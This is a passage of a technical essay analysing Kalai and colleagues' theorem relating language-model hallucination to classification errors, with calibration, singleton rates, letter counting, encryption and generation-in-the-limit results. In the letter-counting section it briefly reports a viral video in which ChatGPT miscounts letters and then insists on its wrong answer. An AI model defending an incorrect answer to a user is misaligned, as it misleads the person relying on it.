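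Adding abstentions to the training text would not by itself make a model abstain on the questions it would get wrong. Suppose that half the training responses to every birthday question are "I don't know". The memorising learner that Kalai and colleagues construct copies the abstention rate for each prompt and has no calibration gap at any threshold. It would abstain on half the questions about unknown people and get almost all of the other half wrong, for an error rate of 0.0997. It would also abstain on half the questions it could have answered. Abstentions in ordinary text depend on what the writers did not know, which has little to do with what the model will fail to learn.

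After pretraining, developers who know which birthdays a model has not learned can train it on responses that say "I don't know" for those people and give the true date for everyone else. Relative to this distribution, the abstainer has a δ of zero and makes no classification errors, so the bound is again below zero. A gap measured against pretraining text may therefore disappear when measured against text that shows the desired behaviour.

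Rewarding only correct answers, by contrast, favours guessing over abstaining. The abstainer answers 80% of questions correctly, while the original model and the guesser are each expected to answer 80.05% correctly. The difference is small because a random date is nearly always wrong. If a clue made one date 10% likely for an unknown person and left the others equally likely, a calibrated model that samples its answer would be right only 1.2% of the time, while a model that always gives the most likely date would be right 10% of the time. Training for accuracy therefore favours always giving the most likely answer, even when it is usually wrong. According to a summary of Vempala's talk, post-training of this kind destroys calibration.

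The measurements suggest that at least part of the gap in real post-trained models resembles the guesser's. The only responses on the GPT-4 test were A, B, C and D, so the loss of calibration can't have come from abstaining. The post-trained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were also mostly overconfident. Kalai and Vempala presented the GPT-4 plots as a sign that post-training reduces hallucination but worsens calibration. Both may have happened, but the plots show only the loss of calibration.

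### "Inevitable only for base models"

Kalai and colleagues head one passage of their paper "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". The word "only" is justified because a model that abstains whenever it lacks the answer makes no errors, and developers can train a model away from the pretraining distribution. The theorem then requires a large δ, but this is not a problem, since a chatbot doesn't need to abstain as rarely as people do on the internet.

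"Inevitable" is stronger than what they prove. The conclusion that base models have a small gap depends on the argument from the slope, an assumption about what training finds, and measurements of related kinds of calibration. A developer who stopped pretraining early, or used a network that could not represent the rescaling, might produce a base model with a large gap. The theorem would not guarantee that such a model makes errors, though it still could, as the guesser does.

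Later training may not remove the errors. Once a post-trained model's calibration gap δ is large enough, this lower bound no longer implies that the model makes errors, but whether it has stopped inventing birthdays depends on which responses gained probability. We have to count its errors to find out, because δ is the same whether the model learned to abstain or to guess.

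## Causes of misclassification that carry over to generation

The inequality implies that a calibrated base model must generate errors when no available classifier can do well on the Is-It-Valid problem and erroneous responses far outnumber valid ones. Kalai and colleagues discuss five causes of poor classification. They prove bounds for arbitrary facts, for models that cannot represent the pattern in the data, and for problems that would take too long to solve. They offer examples and an analogy with classification, but no theorem, for prompts unlike the training data and for false training text.

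### Arbitrary facts

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a standard measure of how hard a classification problem is to learn. It is the size of the largest set of test cases for which every combination of labels is possible. The larger it is, the more training examples a learner needs in the worst case. If we pick one possible birthday for each person, any combination of those dates could be correct, so the VC dimension is as large as the number of people. A learner that knows some people's birthdays can't use them to work out the others.

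Kalai and colleagues study a simple version of this situation. Each prompt c has a set R_c of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct. The correct answer is chosen uniformly at random, independently for each prompt. The training distribution gives the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" (IDK) the rest of the time. Every prompt therefore has two valid responses and |R_c| − 1 errors. In the birthday example, α_c was 1 for everyone.

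Suppose the training data contain no answer to a certain prompt, either because the prompt doesn't occur or because the only response to it is IDK. As with the absent birthdays, we can treat the correct answer as drawn after training ends, so without IDK every classifier would be right half the time on average. When the valid test cases include IDK, the expected misclassification rate on this prompt is still at least α_c/2.

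Doubling this and averaging over prompts, we find that 2 × err_iiv is at least roughly the probability that a fresh training example would answer a prompt the existing data leave unanswered. We can't observe this probability, but we can estimate it from the training examples. An example set aside at random answers a prompt that the rest leave unanswered exactly when it is the only answer to its prompt. The share of such examples, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, sr, is therefore a good estimate of the probability. This method is called Good–Turing estimation.

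Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper, which became Theorem 3 in *Nature*, combines this estimate with the main inequality. For any algorithm that learns from N training examples, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/(smallest |E_c|) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The second term is the size ratio, and the third allows for unlucky samples. There is also a nearly matching upper bound. The memorising learner from earlier sections has no calibration gap, and with probability at least 99% its error rate is at most

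sr − sr/(largest |E_c| + 1) + 13/√N.

So no calibrated learner can do much better than memorising when the data set is large. The comparison slightly overstates how well memorising works, because the memorising learner requires the correct abstention rate for unseen prompts, which the training data don't contain.

The table shows both bounds for birthday questions with a singleton rate of 0.20 and no calibration gap.

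| Training examples N | Correction (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Lower bound for any calibrated learner | Upper bound for the memorising learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | below zero | 0.329 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 0.189 | 0.200 |

With fewer than about 7,900 examples, the correction exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no information about any data set. Most of the correction at small N probably comes from loose steps in the proof, since the standard deviation of the singleton rate is at most 1/√N, or 0.01 for 10,000 examples. But the theorem as stated needs a lot of data, and N counts only examples of the kind under study, so text on other subjects doesn't count toward a bound for birthdays alone.

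Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect base models to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. These must be percentages of training examples (the singleton rate) and of prompts, not of people. Suppose a million training examples mention each of 1,000 celebrities 800 times and each of 200,000 other people once. The singleton rate is 0.20, although more than 99% of the people appear only once.

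The theorem is also consistent with the model getting all 200,000 of those people's birthdays right, as the memorising learner does. That learner's errors are about people who don't appear in the data, and the singleton rate estimates how often new prompts will be about them.

### Facts the model has seen but not stored

Real networks may not retain everything they have seen once. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo et al., 2026) analyses a learner that is trained on every fact but can store only a limited amount of information about each. In the paper's set-up, a small, randomly chosen fraction of a large pool of plausible claims is true, and the rest are false. The learner gives each claim a score and accepts those whose scores pass a threshold.

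If the scores hold at most R nats of information per fact, a threshold that accepts every true claim provably also accepts at least a fraction e^−R of the false ones, in the limit where true claims become a vanishing share of the pool. With one nat per fact, the classifier accepts at least about 37% of the false claims. Reducing that to one in 364 requires storing at least 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) per fact, about enough to specify a day of the year.

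Raising the threshold reduces the number of false claims accepted but also means rejecting some true ones. Under Xu and colleagues' formula for this trade-off, the missed-valid rate and the accepted-error rate add up to at least 0.33 when R is 1, wherever we put the threshold. The 2025 inequality carries this classification result over to generation. If the training distribution gives all the facts equal weight, a calibrated model with this much memory must have an average error rate of at least about 0.33, even though its training text left nothing out.

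Learning rules takes up memory that a model could otherwise use for facts. Xu and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts about how entities are related. Some were arbitrary, and others could be derived from rules, such as that a father's mother is a grandmother. With the numbers of training facts held constant, models of a given size accepted more false facts when there were more rules to learn. Larger models did better. The experiments were small and did not measure how much memory the models used for rules and for facts, but they suggest a fact that is easy for a large model can be effectively arbitrary for a small one.

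### Models that cannot represent the pattern

A model can also misclassify when a pattern exists and is evident in the data. Kalai and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the model family contains no good classifier. For example, a program restricted to straight lines cannot separate the inside of a circle from the outside. In the second, the family contains a good classifier, but training did not find it.

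The earlier bound, based on the lowest IIV misclassification rate in a family of classifiers, opt(G), covers only errors caused by a deficient family. Learning theorists call this approach agnostic because it doesn't assume that any member of the family is correct.

Learning theorists call this approach agnostic, because it doesn't assume that any member of the family is correct.

Kalai and colleagues use trigram models as an example where we can calculate opt(G). These models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two before it. The example has two equally common prompts, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The possible responses are "her mind" and "his mind", and only the one that matches the pronoun is valid.

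A trigram model predicts the next word from the previous two, which are "out of" in both prompts. It therefore gives "her mind" the same probability after both prompts, and does the same for "his mind". On the IIV test, the four combinations of prompt and response are equally likely. Whatever the threshold, the classifier gives "her mind" the same label after both prompts, which is correct for one and wrong for the other. The same is true of "his mind". Half the labels are wrong, so opt(G) = 1/2.

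The size ratio here is 1, which makes the main bound useless. But Theorem 3 applies with a constant of 1, since there is one right answer and two choices, so the error rate is at least 1/2. We can confirm this directly. If the model gives "her mind" a probability of q and "his mind" 1 − q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q about the woman and q about the man, which averages to 1/2 for every q.

Training on unlimited error-free text would not help this model. It could take the pronoun into account only if it based each word on the previous eight, and Kalai and colleagues note that such models need exponentially more data as the context gets longer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^8 possible two-word contexts and 10^32 possible eight-word ones. Modern language models use much longer contexts and handle this sentence correctly, so the example mainly shows how the method works.

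### Counting letters

The paper uses letter counting as its modern example of a poor model. It supports the example with a comparison of chatbots in 2025, not a calculation of opt(G). Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a chain of reasoning before its answer, went through the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

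Kalai and colleagues conclude that, assuming the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, R1 is the better model for counting letters. They say reasoning helps overcome one difficulty, which is that models read text as tokens rather than individual letters. A model may receive DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K, four tokens that don't explicitly list their letters, and spelling the word out gives it the letters one at a time.

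This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't show whether V3 has no parameter setting that would let it count reliably without reasoning, or whether such a setting exists and training didn't find it. The chatbots had also been through post-training, so we have no particular reason to expect a small δ. Letter counting therefore illustrates what Kalai and colleagues mean by a poor model, but it isn't an application of their bound.

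Newer models still miscount letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the most advanced models now correctly answer the notorious question of how many Rs are in "strawberry", but that in November 2025 ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still failed on slight variations of it. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could finally answer the strawberry question. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026), a reporter then tried GPT-5.5. It counted three Rs in "strawberry" but only two of the three in "cranberry". The next month, Google's AI Overviews counted two Ms in "Gemini". Divya (2026), in *Google’s AI may be smart enough to write code, but spelling?*, quotes Google as describing counting within words as "a known challenge for LLMs". A viral video described by Landymore (2026),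 in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, shows ChatGPT miscounting the Es in a word and then defending its answer.

People look for such failures and share the funniest ones, so these reports show that errors still happen but not how often. The contrast between "strawberry" and "cranberry" may mean that the fix was specific to certain words, as TechRadar suggests. If so, the model has memorised the answer for "strawberry" as it would an arbitrary fact such as a birthday, even though anyone could work it out by counting.

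*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families scored close to the 33% expected from random answers. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. But these models were already old in 2026 and much smaller than the leading ones.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters. It included questions about how many characters a string contains, but not about how many times a letter occurs. When models answered without reasoning, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Reasoning did not always help, as one Qwen model with 27 billion parameters correctly judged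 whether a string was a palindrome 95% of the time without reasoning and 89% with it.

Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, so the decline alone doesn't prove that tokens are the cause. Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Tokenisers cut random strings into smaller pieces, averaging 1.9 characters per token compared with 3.2 for English. Most comparisons showed no significant difference in accuracy, but random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 that showed one. Such strings are far rarer in training data, so unfamiliarity should have made them harder. The result supports Kalai and colleagues' explanation based on tokens.

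### Problems that take too long

For some problems, the data contain everything a classifier needs, and a suitable program exists, but running it would take too long. Kalai and colleagues use encryption as an example. Two people use a shared secret key to turn messages from a set M into unreadable ciphertexts. Each prompt asks "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the ciphertext of a message drawn uniformly from M. The valid responses are that message and "I don't know", so the other |M| − 1 messages are errors.

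If the encryption is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently tell a true pair of message and ciphertext from a mismatched one, which is what the IIV test requires. Kalai and colleagues say that a classifier β-breaks the encryption, for β between 0 and 1, if its misclassification rate is at most (1 − β)/2. Random guessing is therefore enough for β = 0, while β = 1 requires a classifier that makes no errors.

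A classifier that fails to β-break the encryption has an err_iiv above (1 − β)/2, so twice its err_iiv is more than 1 − β. Putting this and the size ratio into the main theorem gives an error rate of at least

1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ.

Suppose the messages are six-digit codes, so |M| is a million, and the classifier can't get its misclassification rate down to 49.5%, which corresponds to β = 0.01. The bound is then 0.99 − 0.000002 − δ, so a calibrated model gets at least about 99% of its decryptions wrong. Calibration is easy here, since a model that gives every message the same probability has δ = 0.

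Given a few messages with their ciphertexts and unlimited time, someone could usually find the key by trying every possibility, but a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. A stranger's birthday presents a different obstacle, because no amount of computation would reveal a date that the data don't contain.

Encryption is secure only against efficient methods, so the threshold classifier is guaranteed to fail only if the model's probabilities are quick to compute. They are quick to compute for a model that answers directly, but may not be for one that reasons first. A model that reasons first must still nearly always be wrong or abstain, because if it often gave the right decryption after a feasible amount of reasoning, it would itself be an efficient way to break the encryption.

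Kalai and colleagues call the example stylised and say its conclusion is not surprising. They leave the example out of the supplement to the *Nature* version, where they reprint the proofs about arbitrary facts and multiple choice.

### Unfamiliar prompts

Classifiers often do badly on cases that differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. Kalai and colleagues say that errors in language models often have a similar origin. They suggest that a trick question such as whether a pound of lead weighs more than a pound of feathers may be rare in training text and cause some models to answer incorrectly. In a more recent puzzle, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. TechRadar's reporter found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Walking is the sensible answer to most questions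 about 50-metre trips, so the error could be due to distribution shift, but it could also be a failure of reasoning.

The main inequality still holds for unfamiliar prompts, because its proof works for any distribution of prompts. But we no longer have a reason to expect a small calibration gap, δ. Pretraining lowers cross-entropy on the training distribution, so it removes mismatches that matter there. On prompts that rarely occur in training, δ could be large, and the bound would then be uninformative however often the model erred.

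Kalai and colleagues expect even higher error rates when prompts don't come from the model's training distribution, but the rate can rise or fall depending on how the prompts differ. The birthday model has learned the answers to 80% of its training prompts. If users ask mostly about obscure people, and it has learned only 30% of those answers, its error rate rises from 0.1995 to 0.698. If they ask only about celebrities whose birthdays it has learned, the error rate falls to zero. Real users may well ask about unfamiliar things more often than the training text discusses them, but the theory doesn't establish this.

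### False training text

Language models also reproduce falsehoods from their training text. Kalai and colleagues expect noisy data to raise error rates, but this remains unproved because the main theorem assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods.

It is possible to see how much the proof depends on clean data. The assumption enters where the proof equates the missed-valid rate with the share of training text below the threshold. Suppose instead that a share ε of the training text is false, and that the valid half of the IIV test comes from the true part. The share of training text below the threshold is then at least (1 − ε) times the missed-valid rate. The other steps are unchanged, so

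err ≥ accepted-error rate + (1 − ε) × missed-valid rate − size ratio − δ.

For given classification rates, a small amount of false text therefore lowers the guaranteed minimum by at most ε and does not raise it.

The actual error rate can still go up. Suppose that 5% of the training responses about each person give the same wrong date, and that the birthday model reproduces these proportions for the people it has learned. It then gives a wrong date in 5% of its responses about them, in addition to nearly all of its responses about unknown people, which raises its error rate from 0.1995 to 0.2395. But the lower bound falls from 0.1945 to 0.187. The copied dates contribute little to the bound because each is only one of 364 possible errors about that person.

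Noise does not have to raise the error rate. A model that always gave the most common date for each person it had learned would ignore the 5% of dates that are wrong and keep its error rate at 0.1995. Its calibration gap would be only 0.04, since 80% of its output but 76% of the training text would be above the threshold. Pretraining discourages ignoring the wrong dates, because a model that gives them no probability has infinite cross-entropy on text that contains them. Later training can encourage it, and Kalai and colleagues note that post-training reduces some copied errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

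## Is generating valid text harder than judging it?

Kalai and colleagues argue informally that generation is harder than classification, because generating a valid response implicitly requires answering "Is this valid?" about every candidate response, while judging requires answering it about only one. But a speaker doesn't have to consider every possible sentence. A tourist who has memorised ten sentences of Hungarian can say them without error and not know whether an eleventh is grammatical.

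What the proof supports is narrower. Rearranging the main inequality gives

err_iiv ≤ (err + size ratio + δ)/2.

For the birthday questions, where the size ratio is 0.0055, a model with an error rate of 0.02 and a calibration gap of 0.01 misclassifies at most 1.8% of the IIV cases. Anyone who can read such a model's probabilities can therefore also use it to judge whether text is valid.

The tourist can avoid errors without contradicting the bound because of the calibration gap, δ. Suppose the training text mentions 1,000 people's birthdays equally often, and a model without prompts has learned 800 of them. If it only generates statements about those 800, it makes no errors. Unlike the model that always abstained about strangers, it leaves out the other 200 people without ever saying "I don't know". Both models have an err_iiv of 0.10 and a δ of 0.20, so the bound again falls below zero.

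Calibration alone does not make a generator usable as a judge. Cryptographers use programs called pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random key into a longer string that looks random. Suppose one of these programs turns 128 bits into 256, and a 256-bit string counts as valid if some key produces it. Generating valid strings is easy, because it only requires choosing a key and running the program. Judging them is the IIV problem, with half the cases coming from the program and half from the remaining strings. This is almost exactly the test that a secure pseudorandom generator is designed to defeat, so no feasible judge does noticeably better than a coin toss.

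The theorem still holds here. If the training text comes from the same program, the generator has no errors and no calibration gap, and the threshold classifier makes no mistakes. But running that classifier requires checking whether any of about 3 × 10^38 keys produces a given string. As with decryption, the generator therefore can't be an ordinary language model that answers directly, but it could be a reasoning model that picks the key during its reasoning and shows only the result.

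### Valid output without knowing the language

The best-known result that seems to suggest otherwise is in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). The paper treats a language as any infinite set of strings, such as the set of all valid statements. A learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages, one of which is the true language. An adversary shows the learner strings from the true language one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner never sees an invalid string and gets no feedback. It can check whether a string belongs to a given candidate, but not whether it belongs to the true language.

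In the older version of this game, the learner must name the true language correctly at every step from some point on. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that this is impossible in general, and in 1980 Dana Angluin identified exactly which sets of candidate languages are exceptions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask the learner only for a new valid string at each step. They proved that a learner can succeed from some finite step onward for every countable list of candidates (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on).

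A simplified version of one of their examples illustrates the difference. The candidates are the set of all integers and, for each integer a, the set of integers from a upward. The adversary starts at 0 and counts upward. At some point the learner must guess "from 0 upward", since that may be the truth. The adversary then shows −1 and continues upward until the learner guesses "from −1 upward", then shows −2, and so on forever. The adversary's infinite sequence includes every integer, so the true language is the set of all integers, but the learner keeps returning to other guesses. Generating is trivial by comparison, because any integer larger than those shown so far is valid under every candidate that fits the data.

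Most lists don't offer such an obvious safe choice. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains why a learner can't simply generate from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples. If a candidate listed before the true language contains all of it plus other strings, no example will ever contradict that candidate, so the learner will never move past it and may generate invalid strings forever.

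Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm instead works down a chain of candidate languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a chain in which every language fits the examples so far and is a subset of those before it. At step n, the learner generates from the last language in the chain found among the first n candidates. After enough steps, the true language is in the chain and every language after it is a subset of it, so the output is valid.

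Suppose, for instance, that the candidate sets are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and that the learner has seen 12 and 20. The multiples of 1, of 2 and of 4 all fit, and each set contains the next. The number 24 is valid whichever of these sets is the true one. But 6 is valid only if the true set is the multiples of 1 or of 2, so a judge would have to know which set is true.

A generator that avoids errors may produce only a small part of the language, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan point out. In the 2025 inequality, this narrowness appears as a calibration gap, δ. Suppose the texts are the numbers from 1 to 10,000, and the valid ones are the multiples of 10, which are equally common in training text. A cautious model that generates only multiples of 40, each with the same probability, never errs. Its threshold classifier misses three quarters of the valid texts, so 2 × err_iiv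 is 0.75. But δ is also 0.75, because all of the model's output but only a quarter of the training text lies above the threshold. The ratio of valid texts to invalid ones is 0.11, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is −0.11.

The two results also differ in where the examples come from. An adversary can show only multiples of 40 for as long as it likes. If the examples were random multiples of 10, the chance of 20 in a row being multiples of 40 would be less than one in a trillion, so a learner would soon have reason to generate other multiples of 10. Pretraining also uses random samples.

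Error-free generation in this game need not be narrow. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that Kleinberg and Wei have since found an algorithm that covers at least half of the true language for any countable list of languages. "Half" refers to density as one goes through the language in a fixed order, and it is the best possible guarantee because the learner may not repeat the adversary's strings. So a learner can be broad and eventually free of errors without ever identifying the language. This doesn't conflict with the 2025 inequality, because the half consists of everything the algorithm outputs over an infinite run, and each output draws on more examples than the last. There is no fixed distribution over texts at any step to compare with the training distribution.

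This game also gives no figure for how many errors a learner makes before it succeeds, or for when it succeeds. Panigrahi and colleagues relax the rules so that an algorithm may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. That rate is a fraction of time steps, which is different from a generation error rate. The relaxation matters only for collections too large to list, because every countable collection already allows generation with finitely many errors.

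### Deciding whether a model ever errs

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, put a judge into the same game. The judge sees valid strings one at a time and can ask whether particular strings belong to G, the set of strings that a language model generates. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains any invalid strings. They proved that a judge can do this for a collection of languages exactly when a learner can identify the languages in it.

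The example of the integers again shows why. Suppose the model generates every integer, so that it hallucinates unless the true language is the set of all integers. When the adversary shows 0, 1, 2 and so on, the judge must at some point declare that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds −1 and continues until the judge declares this again, then adds −2, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so the model does not hallucinate, yet the judge has declared infinitely often that it does.

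For this collection, generation is easy and detection is impossible, the reverse of the order that Kalai and colleagues claim. One reason is that the judge must give a single verdict on an infinite set of outputs, in which one invalid string counts as much as a million. A judge that ruled on one string at a time could accept the strings it had already seen and reject the rest. Every valid string eventually appears and no invalid one does, so this judge would eventually be right about each string, though at any given moment it would wrongly reject nearly all the valid ones. The IIV test instead scores a judge at a fixed moment on randomly chosen cases.

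The other feature is the data. Karbasi and colleagues' judge receives only valid strings, while the training set for IIV includes labelled errors. They show that detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages if the judge instead receives every string, correctly labelled as valid or invalid. The judge uses the first candidate language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of the true language differs from it on some string, so the judge rejects that candidate once the string's label arrives. After finitely many steps, the judge reaches the true language and can check the model's outputs one by one.

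Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. That seems a stretch, because their proof relies on a label for every possible string, whereas human raters label a tiny share of what a model might say. If the question is a stranger's birthday, labeling the true date as valid would give the model the fact it was missing. To illustrate their negative result, they claim that no detector exists for the collection of languages made up of the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, but this appears to be a mistake. The greatest common divisor of the examples seen so far eventually settles on the right number, so a learner can identify these languages, and their own theorem then implies that a detector exists.

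Their impossibility result also does not apply in the setting of the 2025 paper, where the set of plausible texts is finite. Only finitely many languages are then possible, and Angluin's characterisation implies that a learner can identify any of them in the limit. With unlimited examples, everyone's birthday eventually appears. The bound for arbitrary facts still holds on a finite set because it concerns the birthdays that have not yet appeared.

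### A fixed number of examples

A guarantee that generation will eventually succeed is weak. Li, Raman and Tewari study stricter guarantees in *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024). Generation is uniform if one fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every language in the collection, and non-uniform if the number may depend on the language but not on the order of the examples. They cite a result by Charikar and Pabbaraju that a learner cannot achieve non-uniform generation in general if it can only check whether strings belong to candidate languages, although such checks are enough for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm to succeed eventually.

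Classifiers in learning theory are also ordinarily required to learn from a fixed number of examples, so generating and judging can be compared here on similar terms. Neither is easier in general. Suppose that every candidate language contains all the even numbers and an arbitrary set of odd ones. A generator needs no examples, since it can list even numbers. A judge faces the birthday problem, because whether each odd number belongs to the language is a separate fact that no quantity of other examples reveals.

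For the opposite case, suppose the candidates come in pairs. The two members of pair n share exactly n strings, and different pairs share none. An adversary can show a generator only the n shared strings of some pair. Any new string is then invalid for at least one of the two members, and because n can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples is enough. Classification is easy for this collection, whose VC dimension is 1. The judge receives random labelled examples and may misclassify a small share of test cases. If strings outside the shared part are too rare to appear in training, they are also rare in the test.

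Both examples are consistent with the 2025 inequality. In the example with even numbers, a generator that never outputs an odd number is badly calibrated if odd numbers are common in its training text. In the example with pairs, judging is good but generation is bad, which the inequality allows because it only sets a lower bound on generation errors.

### Building a generator out of a judge

Even if judging is easier than generating, a generator that relies on an accurate judge can still be wrong most of the time. For example, a judge of birthdays that accepts the true date and four wrong ones for every person gets only 0.55% of the IIV cases wrong. To generate a birthday, we can propose dates at random until the judge accepts one, which is called rejection sampling. This takes 73 proposals on average, and the accepted date is wrong four times out of five.

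For the output to be mostly valid, the judge must accept far fewer errors than valid responses. If it accepts nearly all valid responses, the fraction of errors it accepts must therefore be well below the ratio of valid responses to errors. As valid responses become rarer, the 2025 bound becomes more informative, and a judge must be more accurate to serve as a generator.

Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, study when the conversion is possible in a reasonable time. Their texts are strings of n bits, and an unknown rule from a known class determines which are valid. Their example is Python programs that compile and ones that don't. The learner receives random valid strings, all equally likely, and must produce a program that generates strings with almost the same distribution. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between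 the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of strings.

This standard rules out the cautious generators of the earlier sections. If the distance is at most ε, then the generation error rate and the calibration gap are each at most ε, and the rearranged inequality gives err_iiv ≤ ε plus half the size ratio. A generator that succeeds in Kalavasis and colleagues' sense is therefore always a good IIV judge in principle. It may not be possible to run that judge, though, because Kalavasis and colleagues require only a program that generates strings, not one that computes their probabilities.

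Data is not the obstacle to going the other way. Kalavasis and colleagues note that, with unlimited computing time, the number of examples needed to learn to generate scales with the VC dimension, as it does for classification. The difficulty is time. If 2^50 of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits are valid, rejection sampling needs about 10^15 proposals for each valid string. Ordinary accuracy is also a poor guide here, because a judge that rejects everything is right about all but one string in 10^15. (The IIV test would catch that judge, since half of its cases are valid.)

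Their solution manufactures the missing errors:

1. Find any rule in the class that accepts all the valid examples. With enough examples, it accepts nearly all valid strings, but perhaps a vast number of invalid ones as well.
2. Draw random strings that the rule accepts. Since valid strings are a tiny minority of these, the draws are almost certainly all errors, and nobody has to label them.
3. Find a second rule that accepts the valid examples and rejects these errors. Keep only the strings that both rules accept, which with high probability cuts the accepted set at least in half.
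4. Repeat, up to n times, until the accepted set is no more than moderately larger than the valid set.
5. Train one more classifier within this smaller set and use it for rejection sampling, which is now fast.

The method needs fast ways to fit rules to labelled examples and to count and sample the strings that satisfy up to n rules at once. It also needs a classification learner that can work from averages over the data instead of individual examples. The most demanding requirement is sampling from several rules at once, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that it cannot simply be dropped. If a certain kind of secure digital signature exists, there is a class of rules for which classification is fast to learn and anyone who knows the rule can quickly generate valid strings, but no fast algorithm can learn to generate them from examples.

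The 2025 reduction from judging to generating shows that generating is at least as hard as judging, under its conditions. The signature example is better support for "harder" because generating is strictly harder in that case. However, judging can be harder if we require more of the judge. Kalavasis and colleagues also construct a class for which generation is fast to learn but online classification is not, assuming that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert) exist. In online classification, an adversary chooses the test cases and the learner may make only a few mistakes in total. This second result doesn't apply to IIV, which uses random cases.

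Generating valid text would still be difficult with access to a perfect judge. Kalai and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Hanneke, Kalai, Kamath and Tzamos in which a learner trains a generator while asking a validity oracle, such as a human, whether particular outputs are valid. The method needs a reasonable amount of data but more than a reasonable amount of computation.

### Asking a model for its verdict

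People who use a chatbot as a judge usually ask it whether a statement is true, rather than looking up the statement's probability. The chatbot's verdict depends on the probability of "yes" after a question like "Was she born on 3 July?", whereas the threshold classifier depends on the probability of "3 July" after "When was she born?" Because these are different prompts, the definition of a language model doesn't require the responses to agree. The theorem applies to verdicts only if we treat them as generated answers to a separate set of true-or-false questions.

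When a fact is absent from the data, such as a stranger's birthday, the method of judging doesn't matter, because every method gets half of the IIV cases about it wrong on average. The method matters when the model has the information but doesn't use it in a direct answer. A model that miscounts letters when it answers at once might give the correct verdict after spelling the word out. Its accuracy as a judge would then be much higher than 1 − err_iiv, but its error rate in direct answers would be unchanged.

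Karbasi and colleagues survey experiments from 2023 and 2024 that had mixed results on how well models judge text. Kamoi and others found that language models were poor at detecting errors in other models' responses. Tyen and others found that even a little human feedback greatly improved detection. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states, using sentences labelled correct or incorrect, and it significantly outperformed methods based on the model's probabilities.

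This last result is the most relevant to the reduction, which uses only probabilities. It suggests that a network can contain information about truth that isn't reflected in its probabilities, in which case err_iiv understates how much information the network has. The lower bound for that model still holds, because the model generates text from those same probabilities. But the result comes from comparing particular detection methods on particular sentences, not on uniformly random errors, and the models are now old.

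In a newer experiment, Kalai and colleagues had models check their own answers. They tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the first answer counted as the response; otherwise, the model abstained. This reduced the number of both wrong and right answers for all four models.

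The running example shows how both can happen. When the birthday model guesses uniformly for a stranger, two guesses agree only once in 365 times, so the check lowers its error rate from 0.1995 to about 0.0005 and removes almost no correct answers. If a model gives the true date a probability of 0.7 and one wrong date 0.3, the check lowers its errors from 30% to 9%, but also lowers its correct answers from 70% to 49%. The check catches no errors when a model always gives the same wrong date. The judge in this experiment only had to compare two answers, which is easier than deciding whether either is true. The experiment therefore shows that models can use their own inconsistency, not that they judge facts better than they state them.

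### Measuring the two rates on one model

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the reduction with examples but do not measure err_iiv on a real model. For follow-up experiments, they cite a study by Miao and Kearns on hallucination, calibration and the singleton rate.

For birthdays, a direct measurement would be easy. A researcher could ask an open base model for the birthdays of 1,000 people whose dates are on record, using a fixed format, and compute the probability of each of the 365 dates and of "I don't know". Once each person's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, they determine the error rate, the missed-valid and accepted-error rates, and the calibration gap, without sampled responses or human graders. The researcher would only have to assume the training distribution, which in the running example gives the true date every time.

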